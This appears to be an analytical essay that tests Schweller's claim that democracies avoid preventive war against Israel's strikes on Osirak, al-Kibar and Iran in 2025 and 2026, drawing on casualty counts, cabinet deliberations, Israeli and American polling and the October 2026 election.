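The raids count most heavily against the moral objection. Begin took public credit for Osirak and announced that Israel would not let any enemy develop weapons of mass destruction, a policy that became known as the Begin doctrine. He evidently did not expect Israelis to object to striking first. Kennan's argument about secrecy also fails here, because small groups of Israeli ministers and officers planned both raids for months without the target learning of them. Only the argument about the burden of war is unaffected, since no Israelis died in the raids and voters did not have to sacrifice anything.

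A defender of Schweller can reasonably reply that, without the threshold, every use of force to slow a rival would count as preventive war, including sabotage and assassination, both of which Israel has used against Iran's nuclear programme. A government may be willing to drop sixteen bombs on Iraq and still refuse to send an army. Schweller was trying to explain decisions about war, not every hostile act.

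But battle deaths are a poor way to identify such decisions, since they depend heavily on the target's response. A better test is what response the attacker expected and was willing to accept. By that test, the raids on Osirak and al-Kibar were preventive strikes and not small wars, because Israel had good reason to think that neither Iraq nor Syria would fight. They still show a democracy acting on the reasoning that Schweller thought democracies reject. His claim holds for the raids only because Israel could act on that reasoning without a war.

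### How close Iran was in June 2025

On 13 June 2025 about 200 Israeli aircraft struck around 100 targets in Iran, including the enrichment plant at Natanz, missile bases and the homes of generals and nuclear scientists. Iran fired back with more than 500 ballistic missiles and about 1,000 drones, which killed around 30 people in Israel. On 22 June American bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on Natanz and Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, and the United States fired cruise missiles at a third site, Isfahan. A ceasefire followed two days later.

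Officials disagreed about how close Iran was to a bomb, partly because they were measuring different things. One measure was how soon Iran could enrich enough uranium for one. Nuclear weapons usually contain uranium enriched to about 90 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Shortly before the attack, the IAEA reported that Iran had 408.6 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent.

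The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as enough for a bomb, and 42 kilograms of the 60 percent material contains that much (42 × 0.6 = 25.2). Iran therefore had enough for nine bombs if it enriched the material further, the number Netanyahu gave when he announced the attack. Most of the enrichment work comes before the 60 percent stage. In May the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency thought Iran could probably produce enough for a first bomb in less than a week.

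The other measure was how soon Iran could turn the uranium into a working weapon. Netanyahu said that Iran had recently taken steps to do this that it had never taken before, and could have a weapon within a year or even a few months. But in March the American director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had told Congress that Iran was not building a weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not restarted the programme he suspended in 2003. The IAEA had no credible sign of a continuing, organised weapons programme, although on 12 June its board found, for the first time since 2005, that Iran was in breach of its inspection obligations.

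The public evidence therefore supports Netanyahu's claim about uranium much better than his claim about weapons. Israel may have had secret evidence that its allies did not have or did not believe. Even if his claim about weapons was right, it was that Iran was about to get a bomb, not that Iran was about to attack, so the word "imminent" does not make the war preemptive.

He also said that Iran was preparing to build enough ballistic missiles to have tens of thousands within three years. A threat three years away is the kind that leads to preventive war.

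### Whether Israel and Iran were already at war

A stronger objection is that Israel and Iran had been fighting since 2024. That April, after Israel bombed an Iranian consulate building in Damascus, Iran fired about 300 drones and missiles at Israel. In October it fired around 200 ballistic missiles after Israel had killed the leaders of Hamas and Hezbollah. Israel struck Iran after each attack. If Israel's June 2025 attack continued this exchange, it did not start a war, preventive or otherwise.

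The timing counts against this view. Israel had already retaliated for Iran's October missile attack that same month, and the two countries then went almost eight months without another direct exchange. When Israel attacked in June, its main justification was the weapons it said Iran would soon have.

The fighting of 2024 helps to explain the decision. Israelis had seen Iran fire at their country and could easily believe that it would use a stronger arsenal, a belief that Levy thinks makes preventive war more tempting. Israel had also learned that it could hit Iran and survive the reply. Besides its long-term fear of Iran, Israel had a temporary opportunity, because Iran was likely to repair its air defences and rearm Hezbollah.

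The June war came close to the threshold of 1,000 military deaths but probably did not reach it. The Iranian government counted 1,062 dead, 786 of them military. HRANA, a human rights group that monitors Iran, counted 1,190, made up of 436 civilians, 435 soldiers and 319 people whose status it could not establish. If all 319 were soldiers, the military total would be 754. Israel's military losses were tiny, so on either count the two sides' combined military deaths were more than 200 short of the threshold.

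A coder would probably leave the twelve-day war off the Correlates of War list, mainly because too few soldiers died. That seems wrong, because Israel's leaders accepted a war when they ordered the attack. Israel sent 200 aircraft in the opening wave, killed the heads of Iran's armed forces, and prepared its own population for heavy missile fire before the first missile arrived. This is the clearest case so far of a democracy choosing war mainly for preventive reasons.

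### What the June attacks left behind

Trump announced that the American strikes had "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's enrichment sites. In a leaked preliminary assessment, the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that they had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by only months. The CIA director, John Ratcliffe, thought Iran would need years to rebuild the main sites. In early July the Pentagon estimated that the attacks had set the programme back one to two years, while the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months.

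These estimates are hard to compare because rebuilding an enrichment plant, producing weapons-grade uranium and making a bomb take different amounts of time. The most important unknown was the uranium Iran had already enriched. According to Guldogan (2026), in *Vance says nuclear inspectors to return to Iran under peace deal*, about 450 kilograms of it reportedly lay under the debris of the sites Israel and the United States had hit. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, confirmed that it was under the rubble and said there were no immediate plans to retrieve it.

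Iran also stopped inspectors from visiting the sites. In February 2026 it told the IAEA that normal inspections were legally untenable because of threats and acts of aggression against it. The agency found no evidence that Iran was making a weapon, but it could not confirm that enrichment had stopped or say how much uranium was left or where it was.

Israel and the United States therefore knew less about the programme at the start of 2026 than they had a year earlier. In Debs and Monteiro's theory, a strong state is most likely to attack on thin evidence in this situation.

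### The war of 2026

On 28 February 2026, while American and Iranian officials were still negotiating, the United States and Israel launched hundreds of air strikes across Iran. The strikes killed Khamenei and several other senior officials on the first day. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases and allies around the Persian Gulf. It also closed the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping, which caused a global fuel crisis. On 7 April Trump announced a two-week ceasefire, which he later extended.

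This war clearly passes the threshold. Estimates of the dead in Iran alone range from 3,375, from the United Nations' humanitarian office, to 7,650, from the Kurdish human rights group Hengaw. HRANA counted 3,684 and the Israeli army claimed 6,000. These totals include civilians, whom the Correlates of War rules exclude, but even on the lowest count the war would qualify if 30 percent of the dead were soldiers. In June 2025, soldiers made up half of the dead whose status HRANA could establish, and about three-quarters on the Iranian government's count.

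| Attack | Military deaths | Above the war threshold? | What the attacker feared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Osirak, 1981 | About 10 | No | A reactor weeks or months from starting up |
| Al-Kibar, 2007 | Unknown, probably few | No | A reactor close to starting up |
| Iran, June 2025 | 435 to 786 | Probably not | A bomb within a year, and many more missiles |
| Iran, 2026 | Almost certainly over 1,000 | Yes | Iran's recovery, along with several other motives |

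Israel struck first in both 2025 and 2026. Treating the two as one war with a long pause would not help Schweller, because Israel would still have started it and the deaths of June 2025 would add to the death toll.

The United States had lost 23 service members by late October, according to the Pentagon. Both it and Israel lost far fewer people than Schweller had in mind when he wrote about voters and the burden of war. The financial cost was high, however, at $48.3 billion by the Pentagon's November estimate. A government that expects to lose dozens of soldiers faces less resistance than one that expects to lose thousands, which is one reason why preventive wars by democracies may usually be air campaigns.

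### Several reasons for one war

The 2026 attack on Iran is hard to classify because its motive is disputed. Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, called the opening strikes a "pre-emptive attack" to remove threats to Israel. But Iran denied planning an attack on the United States, and Senator Mark Warner, whom the administration had briefed before the war, said there was no evidence that Iran was going to strike the Americans first.

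Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, made an unusual argument for preemption. He said Israel was going to attack Iran anyway and Iran would then have hit American bases, so the United States had to act. If he was right, the Americans faced imminent danger only because Israel was about to attack, and the war began with an Israeli decision.

Trump rejected this account. He said he thought the Iranians were going to attack first, and that he might have forced Israel to act.

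American officials also spoke of threats much further in the future. Trump warned that Iran was developing missiles able to reach the United States, although the Defense Intelligence Agency did not expect Iran to be able to build intercontinental missiles before 2035. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, argued that if the United States did not attack, Iran would be able to use its missiles for nuclear blackmail. This is a textbook preventive argument, but it was one of many reasons officials gave for attacking. Trump cited the killing of thousands of Iranian protesters in January, Iran's support for armed groups abroad, and the hostage crisis of 1979. He has also talked of taking Iran's oil.

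On the first day, Trump presented the fall of the Iranian government as the purpose of the war, and both he and Netanyahu called on Iranians to overthrow it. A war for regime change can still be preventive, because a government that survives bombing can replace the buildings it lost and the people killed who knew how to enrich uranium.

If the attacker mainly fears what a particular government will do once it is strong, removing that government looks like a more lasting solution. This is one way to address the commitment problem, since the attacker might believe a new government's promises. The Bush administration reasoned similarly about Saddam Hussein.

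Leaders who don't fear a power shift may also want regime change, so that aim is weak evidence of a preventive motive. A better test is whether the attackers would have gone to war if they had been sure that Iran would never get a bomb or rebuild its missiles. Israel probably would not have, since Netanyahu had wanted to attack Iran's nuclear programme for many years and Iran's missiles can reach Israeli cities.

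The answer is less certain for the United States. On 2 April Trump said he did not care about Iran's enriched uranium because it was deep underground. He may have been excusing a failure to seize it, but the remark would be strange if he had gone to war mainly to stop an Iranian bomb.

One can also question what power shift Israel expected in February 2026, since Iran was in poor condition. Its currency had collapsed in December, the United Nations had restored sanctions, its allies were weaker than they had been for years, and its citizens had risen against the government.

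Iran was weak when Israel attacked, not rising as Germany feared Russia was before 1914. But Levy's definition concerns the direction of change, and Israel expected Iran to recover. Iran's weakness made an attack easier and gave Israel a reason not to wait. It also makes the war look more opportunistic, because Israel's strategy during the fighting suggests it wanted to eliminate Iran as a regional rival, not just delay its weapons.

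The 2026 war was most likely a preventive war for Israel and, for the United States, a war with prevention as one of several motives. This refutes the claim that no democracy has ever started a preventive war, unless the term is limited to wars in which prevention is every attacker's main motive. The war is weaker evidence against the narrower claim about strong opponents, because Iran could not threaten either attacker with defeat, although it could hurt American allies and the world economy and it damaged structures at 24 American military sites.

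### The agreement of June 2026

After the April ceasefire, talks in Pakistan failed and the United States blockaded Iran's ports. In mid-June the United States and Iran reached an interim agreement, which Trump signed on 17 June. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reports that the agreement calls for Iran to dilute its highly enriched uranium and waives American sanctions so that Iran can sell its oil freely.

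American officials made the details sound more settled than they were. The text they read to reporters, which appears in AFP's *US Says Iran Agrees To Dilute Uranium Under Peace Deal* (2026), commits the two sides to discussing a mechanism for dealing with the uranium. The minimum method would be "down blending on site under the supervision of the IAEA", or mixing the enriched uranium with depleted uranium to lower its share of uranium-235. One official described this as a promise by Iran to destroy the stockpile, but added that the description was his own commentary.

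The two sides gave themselves 60 days to work out the rest, and Trump said the United States could resume bombing if Iran did not agree.

Within a week, the United States and Iran were arguing about what they had signed. Grossi said inspectors would certainly visit the enrichment sites because the agreement put the nuclear work under IAEA supervision. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said they would do so only after a final agreement. The Los Angeles Times' *Dispute over nuclear inspections shows how U.S. and Iran are negotiating* (2026) reported the disagreement and noted that Iran was still thought to have enough highly enriched uranium for as many as ten weapons. Two military campaigns had not reduced the number below the nine Netanyahu had estimated a year earlier.

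The agreement also calls into question whether the war was necessary, because diluting uranium comes close to giving up future strength in advance, which a rising state normally cannot do.

Iran could enrich the diluted material again, but that would take much longer than the final step from 60 to 90 percent, and inspectors would have more time to notice. The declining state would then face a slow power shift instead of a sudden one. According to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Iran was willing before the war to dilute or export its most enriched uranium in return for sanctions relief and protection from attack. The two sides were negotiating in Geneva two days before the bombing began.

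On uranium, at least, the attackers seem to have fought for something they might have got by bargaining. They could answer that Iran would have cheated, or that a deal on uranium would have left its missiles and its government in place. The second answer is better, but it implies that the nuclear threat was a smaller cause of the war.

Arnsdorf and DeYoung report in *Vance says Iran agrees to nuclear inspections, as under Obama deal* that Israel did not sign the June agreement and criticised it. A spokesman for Netanyahu said that the Iranian government always lied and cheated. This is a crude form of the commitment problem, since no promise from Iran would satisfy someone who believed that.

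### From July to December 2026

The agreement lasted about three weeks. On 8 July, after Iran attacked three commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz, Trump declared it over. American forces hit about 80 targets, including the Darkhovin nuclear power plant, and restored the blockade. The fighting slowed in August and resumed in September. By then the Americans were fighting largely to reopen the strait, which had been open before the war, so the later stages of the conflict are poor evidence of why it began.

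The dispute over Iran's nuclear program remained unresolved through the autumn. In early November, Trump said that the United States had one or two more targets to "take care of" and mentioned a suspected nuclear complex at Pickaxe Mountain, according to CBS News' *Negotiation push for U.S.-Iran deal punctuated by threats to resume fighting*. Axios reported that Netanyahu was pressing Trump to restart the strikes, but that he preferred to let the negotiations continue.

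The Israeli defence minister called the mission against Iran "still not complete", and Trump told CNN that a return to full-scale war was highly unlikely, though he would order one if necessary, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Mission against Iran ‘still not complete,’ declares Israeli defence minister*. The article also cites an Israeli television report that Netanyahu and the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had tried to organise an operation against Iran in late October, but that Washington had stopped it.

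Israel's demand for more strikes on Iran after two campaigns fits Levy's warning about targets that can rebuild. The Osirak raid lasted less than two minutes, and Israel never bombed Iraq's nuclear programme again. The attackers have damaged much more in Iran but still do not know what is left.

On 4 December Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said that the Strait of Hormuz would stay closed until the United States met all seven of Iran's conditions. Shafaq News' *Iran's Rezaei rejects concessions on Strait of Hormuz* (2026) lists the conditions, which include an end to the blockade, the withdrawal of American forces from around Iran, compensation for war damage and the lifting of sanctions. None concerns the enriched uranium. Iran would discuss a final agreement only after the United States had met the conditions.

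## How far voters, cabinets and opposition parties held Israeli leaders back

Israel's attacks count against Schweller's prediction, but his reasons for it could still be partly right. Voters and institutions might have delayed some attacks, or kept them small, without stopping them all. An Israeli prime minister does have other politicians to persuade. No party has ever won a majority of the Knesset's 120 seats at an election, so every government is a coalition whose members can bring it down, and ministers vote on whether to go to war.

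### Cabinets that waited

In late 1955 Ben-Gurion asked the cabinet to approve seizing the Straits of Tiran. Most ministers refused, led by Sharett, the foreign minister, whom Ben-Gurion had just replaced as prime minister. It is hard to say how much this delayed the 1956 war. Ben-Gurion was waiting for new weapons, so he may not have minded losing the vote.

Sharett remained an obstacle until June 1956, when Ben-Gurion forced him out and made Golda Meir foreign minister. About a week later, Dayan and Peres signed the secret arms agreement with France. The restraint had depended largely on one minister, whom the prime minister could replace without an election.

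Ben-Gurion, helped by a few aides, then agreed with Britain and France to go to war. Most of the cabinet learned of the plan on 28 October, the day before the attack. Ministers from Mapam, a left-wing party, voted against it but stayed in the government. Ben-Gurion also told Begin, then leader of the right-wing opposition, who was delighted.

Ben-Gurion's party, Mapai, gained seven seats at the next election, in 1959. The gain came three years after the war, so it is weak evidence that voters approved of the war, but they evidently did not punish Mapai for it. If Laron is right that Mapai's bosses had seen a war as useful to them, they had judged the voters correctly.

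On 28 May 1967 the cabinet split evenly, with nine ministers in favour of attacking Egypt and nine in favour of giving American diplomacy more time, so Israel waited. That evening the prime minister, Levi Eshkol, stumbled through a radio address that alarmed an already frightened public. The generals pressed him to act, and newspapers and rival parties demanded a stronger government. On 1 June he gave the defence ministry to Dayan and brought Begin into the cabinet, which decided on war three days later.

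In 1967, the divided cabinet delayed the war by about a week, while public opinion pushed the government towards it. The public pressure fits the formal model of Baliga and his colleagues, in which a leader can lose power by failing to stand up to a hostile state. Israelis could see the Egyptian army on their border, so the case is weaker evidence of how they would react to a threat still years away.

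### The votes on the reactors

The reactor raids are a better test, because the danger lay in the future and the government had time to consult. In October 1980 Begin's cabinet approved in principle an attack on Osirak. The deputy prime minister, Yigael Yadin, opposed it, as did the heads of the Mossad and of military intelligence. Begin overruled them and let a small group choose the date.

Shimon Peres, then leader of the opposition Labor Party, found out about the plan and wrote to Begin in May 1981, urging him to drop it. Begin postponed the raid, mainly because he feared that the plan had leaked. Israel carried it out on 7 June, 23 days before a general election.

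Begin thought that Peres might win the 1981 election and would then leave Iraq's reactor alone, so he had a reason to attack it before the vote. An approaching election can give a leader more reason to act if he takes a threat seriously and doubts that his likely successor will deal with it. Schweller's supporters expect the opposite, that elections make leaders leave rising threats for the next government to handle.

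Labor accused Begin of bombing Iraq to win votes. In the election that followed, his party, Likud, won 48 seats to Labor's 47, a margin small enough for the raid to have mattered. But Likud had been recovering in the polls since the spring, after the government cut taxes on consumer goods, so the raid's effect on the result is uncertain. Voters could have punished the government soon after a preventive strike, but they did not.

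In 2007 Olmert told Netanyahu, then the opposition leader, about the attack on the Syrian reactor, and Netanyahu later said he had supported it. Ministers approved the attack on 5 September and left the timing to Olmert, his defence minister and his foreign minister. Olmert was deeply unpopular after the badly run 2006 war in Lebanon, yet he kept quiet about a success that might have helped him, so he does not seem to have acted for electoral gain. Voters could not restrain him, because the government did not tell them what it had done.

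### Protest over Lebanon, and cheaper wars

Israelis turned against the invasion of Lebanon in 1982. Labor supported it at first, while the stated aim was to push the PLO back from the border. Opposition grew as the army advanced to Beirut and more soldiers died. In September a Lebanese militia allied with Israel massacred Palestinians in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps, and a huge crowd, which organisers put at 400,000, gathered in Tel Aviv to demand an inquiry. Sharon lost the defence ministry as a result of the inquiry, and by 1985 Israel had withdrawn from most of Lebanon.

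The protests ended a minister's control of the war and helped to scale it back, but they came after the war had begun and its costs were visible. That supports Schweller's point about the burden of war more than his point about the morality of starting one. Still, Likud lost only seven seats at the 1984 election and stayed in office by sharing power with Labor.

A government can avoid this kind of opposition by making war less of a burden for most voters. Caverley (2011), in *Becoming a Normal Democracy*, starts from the fact that the voter with the middle income earns less than the average. The rich pay most of the taxes that buy aircraft and bombs, whereas conscription and casualties fall on ordinary families. The middle-income voter will therefore prefer an army that uses firepower in place of soldiers. She will also be more willing to support a war of choice, even if firepower is less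 likely to win it, because richer taxpayers pay for most of it.

Caverley applies this to Israel's 2006 war against Hezbollah, in which ministers announced ambitious aims but were reluctant to send in the ground troops needed to achieve them. He argues that the ministers understood this trade-off and that civilian politicians were more sensitive to public opinion than the army was. If he is right, accountability to voters changes how a democracy fights and may make it more willing to start a war.

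The theory fits a raid on a reactor, which placed almost no burden on Israelis. It less clearly fits an attack on Iran, which can fire missiles at Israeli cities and hit rich and poor voters alike.

### The strike on Iran that ministers and generals resisted

The strongest case of restraint is that Israel did not bomb Iran's nuclear sites between 2010 and 2012, when Netanyahu and his defence minister, Ehud Barak, wanted the option of doing so. According to an Israeli television report in 2012, they told the armed forces in 2010 to get ready to attack at short notice. The chief of staff, Gabi Ashkenazi, and the head of the Mossad, Meir Dagan, objected. After he retired, Dagan publicly called the idea stupid.

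Barak gave his own account in recordings that Israeli television broadcast in 2015. He said that in 2010 Ashkenazi would not confirm that the army could carry out the attack. In 2011, he said, Moshe Ya'alon and Yuval Steinitz, two ministers in the inner group of eight, lost their nerve, and in 2012 the possible date clashed with a joint exercise with American forces. Barak had an interest in blaming other people, but his account and the earlier report agree that he and Netanyahu could not persuade enough of their colleagues.

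Some of this restraint had little to do with democracy, since generals also warn dictators against wars they expect to go badly. Ministers who can refuse a prime minister and keep their jobs are closer to what Schweller had in mind, though Ya'alon and Steinitz were not answering to a public that thought preventive war immoral. Israeli polls at the time generally found that most people opposed a strike without American support, which suggests they were worried about the consequences. The Obama administration also strongly opposed a strike.

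Netanyahu may also have been partly bluffing, since the threat of an Israeli attack helped persuade other countries to tighten sanctions on Iran. If so, the cabinet restrained him less than it appears.

The resistance of 2010–12 to striking Iran had faded by June 2025 because the reasons for it no longer held. The rules for deciding on war were much the same, but Hezbollah was weaker, the American president was more open to a strike, and Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023 had left Israelis less willing to live with threats.

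### Support for the war of June 2025

On 12 June 2025, the day before Israel attacked Iran, the opposition failed to pass a bill to dissolve the Knesset. Even so, few Israelis thought the government had attacked for political reasons. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Domestic Response to Operation "Rising Lion"* (2025) reports that only 18 percent of the public put the attack down to politics, compared with 54 percent for the renewed Gaza offensive earlier that year. On 15–16 June, 73 percent of Israelis and 88 percent of Jewish Israelis supported the attack.

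Netanyahu gained little electoral support from the war. A Channel 12 poll after the ceasefire gave Likud 26 seats, four more than before the war, according to The Media Line's *Poll Shows Modest Gains for Netanyahu, but Coalition Still Lacks Majority*. Most of those four seats came from Likud's own coalition partners, and the whole bloc would have won 49, well short of the 61 needed to govern.

### Israeli opinion before and after the attack of 2026

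On 25–29 January 2026, the Israel Democracy Institute polled Israelis on how their country should act if the United States attacked Iran. The institute's *Israelis Divided on Participation in a Potential US Attack on Iran* (2026) reports that 44 percent favoured direct involvement and 50 percent favoured fighting only if Iran attacked Israel first. The sample was 604 Hebrew speakers and 151 Arabic speakers, with a margin of error of 3.57 percentage points, according to The Media Line's *Israelis Split on Joining a US-Led Strike on Iran, New Poll Finds* (2026). Jewish Israelis were almost evenly divided, and only among those firmly on the right did a clear majority favour joining a US attack.

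The Israel Democracy Institute repeated the question in February, shortly before the war, and its *Israeli Voice Index* (2026) shows support for involvement "from the outset, coordinated with the United States" rising five points to 49 percent. If the second sample was about as large as the first, that rise is close to the most that chance alone would normally produce.

The war began on 28 February. The Israel Democracy Institute surveyed 599 people on 2–3 March and found that 82 percent supported the joint attack (*Overwhelming Majority of Jews (93%); Minority of Arabs (26%) Support Operation*, 2026). Two weeks into the war, Deitch, Shafran Gittleman and colleagues at the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), a think tank in Tel Aviv, still found 78.5 percent in favour (*Findings of a Flash Survey*, 2026).

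This majority had gone by July, when an INSS survey of 936 people found 42 percent for a possible pre-emptive strike on Iran and 46 percent against, according to i24NEWS's *Israeli public divided on preemptive Iran strike, trust in government remains low* (2026). INSS had found much the same in January, so opinion had returned to its pre-war level.

The Israel Democracy Institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Israelis Think There is Danger* (2026) reports a survey from 28 July to 2 August that offered four options. The largest group of respondents, 37 percent, wanted Israel to stay out of American attacks unless Iran struck Israel. But 20 percent wanted to persuade the Americans to attack jointly, 18 percent would join if asked, and 16 percent would attack without American agreement.

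| Date in 2026 | Choice offered | For attacking | Against, or only in reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25–29 January | Join an American attack from the outset, or only if Iran attacks Israel | 44% | 50% |
| February | The same | 49% | 44% |
| 2–3 March | Support or oppose the attack under way | 82% | 13% |
| July | Support or oppose a new strike | 42% | 46% |
| 28 July–2 August | Three ways of attacking, or only if Iran attacks Israel | 54% | 37% |

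The polls in the last two rows were taken only weeks apart but gave different results. Many Israelis who would not choose a new strike would apparently support joining an American one. The answers depend so much on the wording that none of these figures reliably measures how many Israelis favour preventive war.

The jump in support for the war between February and March is much too large for wording alone to explain. In January half the sample wanted to fight only if Iran attacked first. In March 18 percent opposed the war or did not know. Even if all of them came from the half that had wanted to wait, about 32 percent of the sample, or nearly two-thirds of that half, must have moved to supporting the war.

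Not all of them had to change their minds, though. By 2 March Iranian missiles were landing in Israel, so people who wanted to fight only if Iran attacked could support the war without contradicting themselves. In a preventive war against an enemy that can hit back, the target's retaliation gives voters a new reason to fight, and the government that struck first can then present the fighting as defence.

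Most opposition politicians also came to support the war. The National (2026) reports that Yair Lapid, the opposition leader, called for Israel to destroy Iran's oilfields and its energy industry on Kharg Island. The pollster Dahlia Scheindlin told the newspaper that opposition parties had stopped trying to distinguish themselves from Netanyahu because almost no Jewish voters disagreed with him about the war. Naama Lazimi, of the left-wing Democrats, was one of the few opposition politicians to ask why Israel was at war again so soon after the government had declared total victory. The Arab parties and most Arab citizens opposed the war much more strongly.

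### What a rally does to restraint

Schweller's mechanism works only if leaders expect voters to punish them. In the earlier example, war was worth 1.3 to the leader and peace 1.2, so a political penalty of 0.15 was enough to prevent the war. Suppose the penalty applies only after the rally has faded, and let *s* be the chance that the leader faces the voters before then. The expected penalty is 0.15 × (1 − *s*), which exceeds war's advantage of 0.1 only if *s* is below one-third. A leader with a better than one-in-three chance of facing the voters during the rally would therefore attack.

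The example assumes that a rally cancels the penalty without winning votes. The Channel 12 poll of June 2025 suggests that this is about right, since the war was very popular but Netanyahu's bloc remained far from a majority. A rally may silence opponents more than it wins new supporters.

Rallies in public support for a war also fade faster as losses and disappointments add up. In late March more than three-quarters of Jewish Israelis still wanted to continue the war, but fewer than in its first week, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Most Jewish Israelis Think PM Netanyahu's Motivation in the War is Security* (2026). Most people also thought Iran was more resilient than the planners had expected.

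The June agreement did more damage. IsraelInfo's *Опрос «Ульпан Шиши» по итогам войны с Ираном* (2026) reports a television poll in which 67 percent called it bad for Israel. In the same poll, 68 percent blamed Trump for the poor result and 56 percent blamed Netanyahu. J-Wire's *The U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026) reports that 92 percent of Israelis thought Iran had won, but this is hard to reconcile with the television poll, in which 37 percent thought Netanyahu had run the war well on the whole.

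These Israelis were angry that the war had failed to remove the threat. Such anger might make the next prime minister more careful about starting a war, or more determined to keep fighting until the threat is gone.

### American voters and an American veto

Americans did not rally behind the war in Iran. The Pew Research Center compared Israeli and American views of it in *Israelis, Palestinians, Americans See War in Iran Differently* (2026), using surveys of 1,001 Israelis from 5 April to 6 May and 5,103 Americans from 20 to 26 April.

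| | Israelis | Americans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The United States was right to attack Iran | About 75% | 38% |
| Difference by party or ethnic group | 87% of Jews and 19% of Arabs thought Israel was right to attack | 70% of Republicans thought the United States was right; 90% of Democrats thought it was wrong |

Even among Israeli Jews who did not support Netanyahu's coalition, 77 percent thought Israel had been right to attack. American opinion split much more sharply by party and barely changed between late March and late April.

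Several differences could explain the contrast between Israeli and American opinion. Israelis had been under fire from Iran and thought its weapons might kill them, and most Jewish Israelis expected the war to make their country safer. Nearly twice as many Americans expected the war to make the United States less safe as expected it to make the country safer. A democratic public can evidently reject a preventive war it does not think necessary for its own safety. This finding is closer to Schweller's view than anything in the Israeli polls.

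But Trump had gone to war anyway. According to Axios' *The Trump-Netanyahu call that changed the Middle East* (2026), the original plan was to strike in late March or early April, which would have given the administration time to win over the public. An American official said that Netanyahu had pushed to move faster. An Israeli official said instead that Trump wanted to attack in early January and Netanyahu asked for a delay. If the American official is right, the administration saw public opinion as something to influence, and gave up even that effort when the moment to strike seemed good.

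After the ceasefire, Trump restrained Israel more effectively than Israeli voters did. Axios' *Netanyahu squeezed between Trump and election year politics* (2026) describes how Netanyahu, under pressure at home to respond to Hezbollah's drones and missiles, promised major strikes on Beirut but backed down when Trump objected.

This happened again in the autumn. According to the Bangladeshi newspaper Ajker Patrika, CNN reported that Netanyahu had tried to persuade Trump to join an attack on Iran before the Israeli election and that Trump had refused. Netanyahu's office called the report fake news. If the report is true, Netanyahu either expected a new attack to win votes or feared, as Begin had in 1981, that his successor would not carry it out. American voters may have restrained Israel indirectly, since the war was unpopular and Trump's party faced congressional elections in November, but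 the reports do not show that this was why he refused.

### The election of October 2026

Israelis voted on 27 October, eight months after the war began. Turnout was 78 percent, the highest since 1999, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *The Elections for the 26th Knesset* (2026). Likud remained the largest party with 27 seats, five fewer than in 2022, and the outgoing coalition won 53 in all. The six lists that had opposed Netanyahu's government won 67. Two of these were Arab-led and together won a record 19 seats.

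Most of the coalition's loss of support came before the second war, so the timing does not fit the punishment that Schweller predicted. The coalition won 64 seats in 2022 and had already fallen to 49 in the Channel 12 poll of June 2025, eight months before that war. A poll in June 2026 put it at 50, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Poll shows Likud party, Benjamin Netanyahu, losing support amid Iran war*, so the second war changed its total very little, if polls by different companies are comparable.

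Some evidence suggests that the war reduced Netanyahu's support on the right. Israel National News' *Pitfall of Expectations* (2026) reports another poll from that June in which his bloc had dropped to 58 seats. The pollster, Tzuriel Sharon, attributed the drop to right-wing voters' disappointment with the war and the agreement that followed. But the two pollsters' results differed by eight seats in the same month, so a loss of one or two seats because of Iran would be impossible to detect.

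Israeli voters say that several issues shape their choice. Israel Democracy Institute's *Israelis Reveal Their Main Considerations in Deciding Which Party to Vote for* (2026) reports that, on 31 August–3 September, 39 percent of Jewish Israelis named a party's position on foreign affairs and security as one of the two most important influences on their vote, and 38 percent named the economy and the cost of living. It also reports that 68 percent called the 7 October attack central to their decision. In Hindustan Times' *Gaza strikes to Iran war*, Tamar Hermann, who ran the survey, doubted that the attack had moved many people from one camp to the other. The institute did not list the Iran war as a separate choice.

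Netanyahu clearly did not think that voters would hold preventive war against him. He centred his campaign on the Iranian threat, with a slogan that offered voters a choice between the right and a nuclear bomb. Two days before the vote, he published an AI-generated picture of a nuclear explosion over Tel Aviv, according to Gândul's *Benjamin Netanyahu a jucat din plin cartea războiului la alegerile din Israel*.

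His main opponent, Gadi Eisenkot, a former chief of staff who leads the centrist Yashar party, favours military strikes on Iran's nuclear programme but opposes a return to full-scale war. He thinks economic pressure is the better way to defeat Iran and that overthrowing its government is unrealistic. Israelis could therefore vote against another large preventive war, but neither leading candidate offered to give up preventive strikes.

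President Isaac Herzog asked Eisenkot to form a government after 67 members of the Knesset recommended him (Azulay, *After meeting Netanyahu, Herzog to task Eisenkot with forming government*, 2026). By 2 December Eisenkot had agreements with all the parties in his bloc but was still short of a majority, and Netanyahu remained caretaker prime minister (Khaleej Times, *Israel's Eisenkot courts ultra-Orthodox parties, again rejects Netanyahu's hand*, 2026). The parties Eisenkot was bargaining with wanted concessions on military service for religious students, and Iran was not among the disputes holding him up.

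## Whether Israel is too unusual to test the claim

Israeli voters and ministers delayed some attacks, but they did not treat preventive war as something a democracy must never do. A defender of Schweller can accept this but argue that Israel is a poor guide to other democracies, so its record narrows the claim without refuting it.

Schweller saw the difficulty. *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* discusses the Sinai campaign, the Osirak raid and the invasion of Lebanon, and its notes cite two studies of the preventive side of the Lebanon war. The notes also record that military spending averaged 49.8 percent of Israel's national budget between 1966 and 1975, and that the ancient Israelites under King David fought two preventive wars, against the Philistines and then against Damascus. These facts make Israel look unusual, but a long enough list of facts would make almost any country look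 unusual.

A fair scope condition should predict which other countries would act like Israel, and someone should have stated it before the awkward cases occurred or for reasons unconnected with them. It should also identify something that weakens the restraint Schweller describes, whereas many proposed conditions only give the state a stronger reason to attack. In the worked example, a political penalty of 0.15 prevented a war until the expected power shift grew larger. A badly frightened democracy that attacks may be doing what any democracy would do in its place. That fits Levy's weaker claim that democracies are more constrained than other states, but not Schweller's claim.

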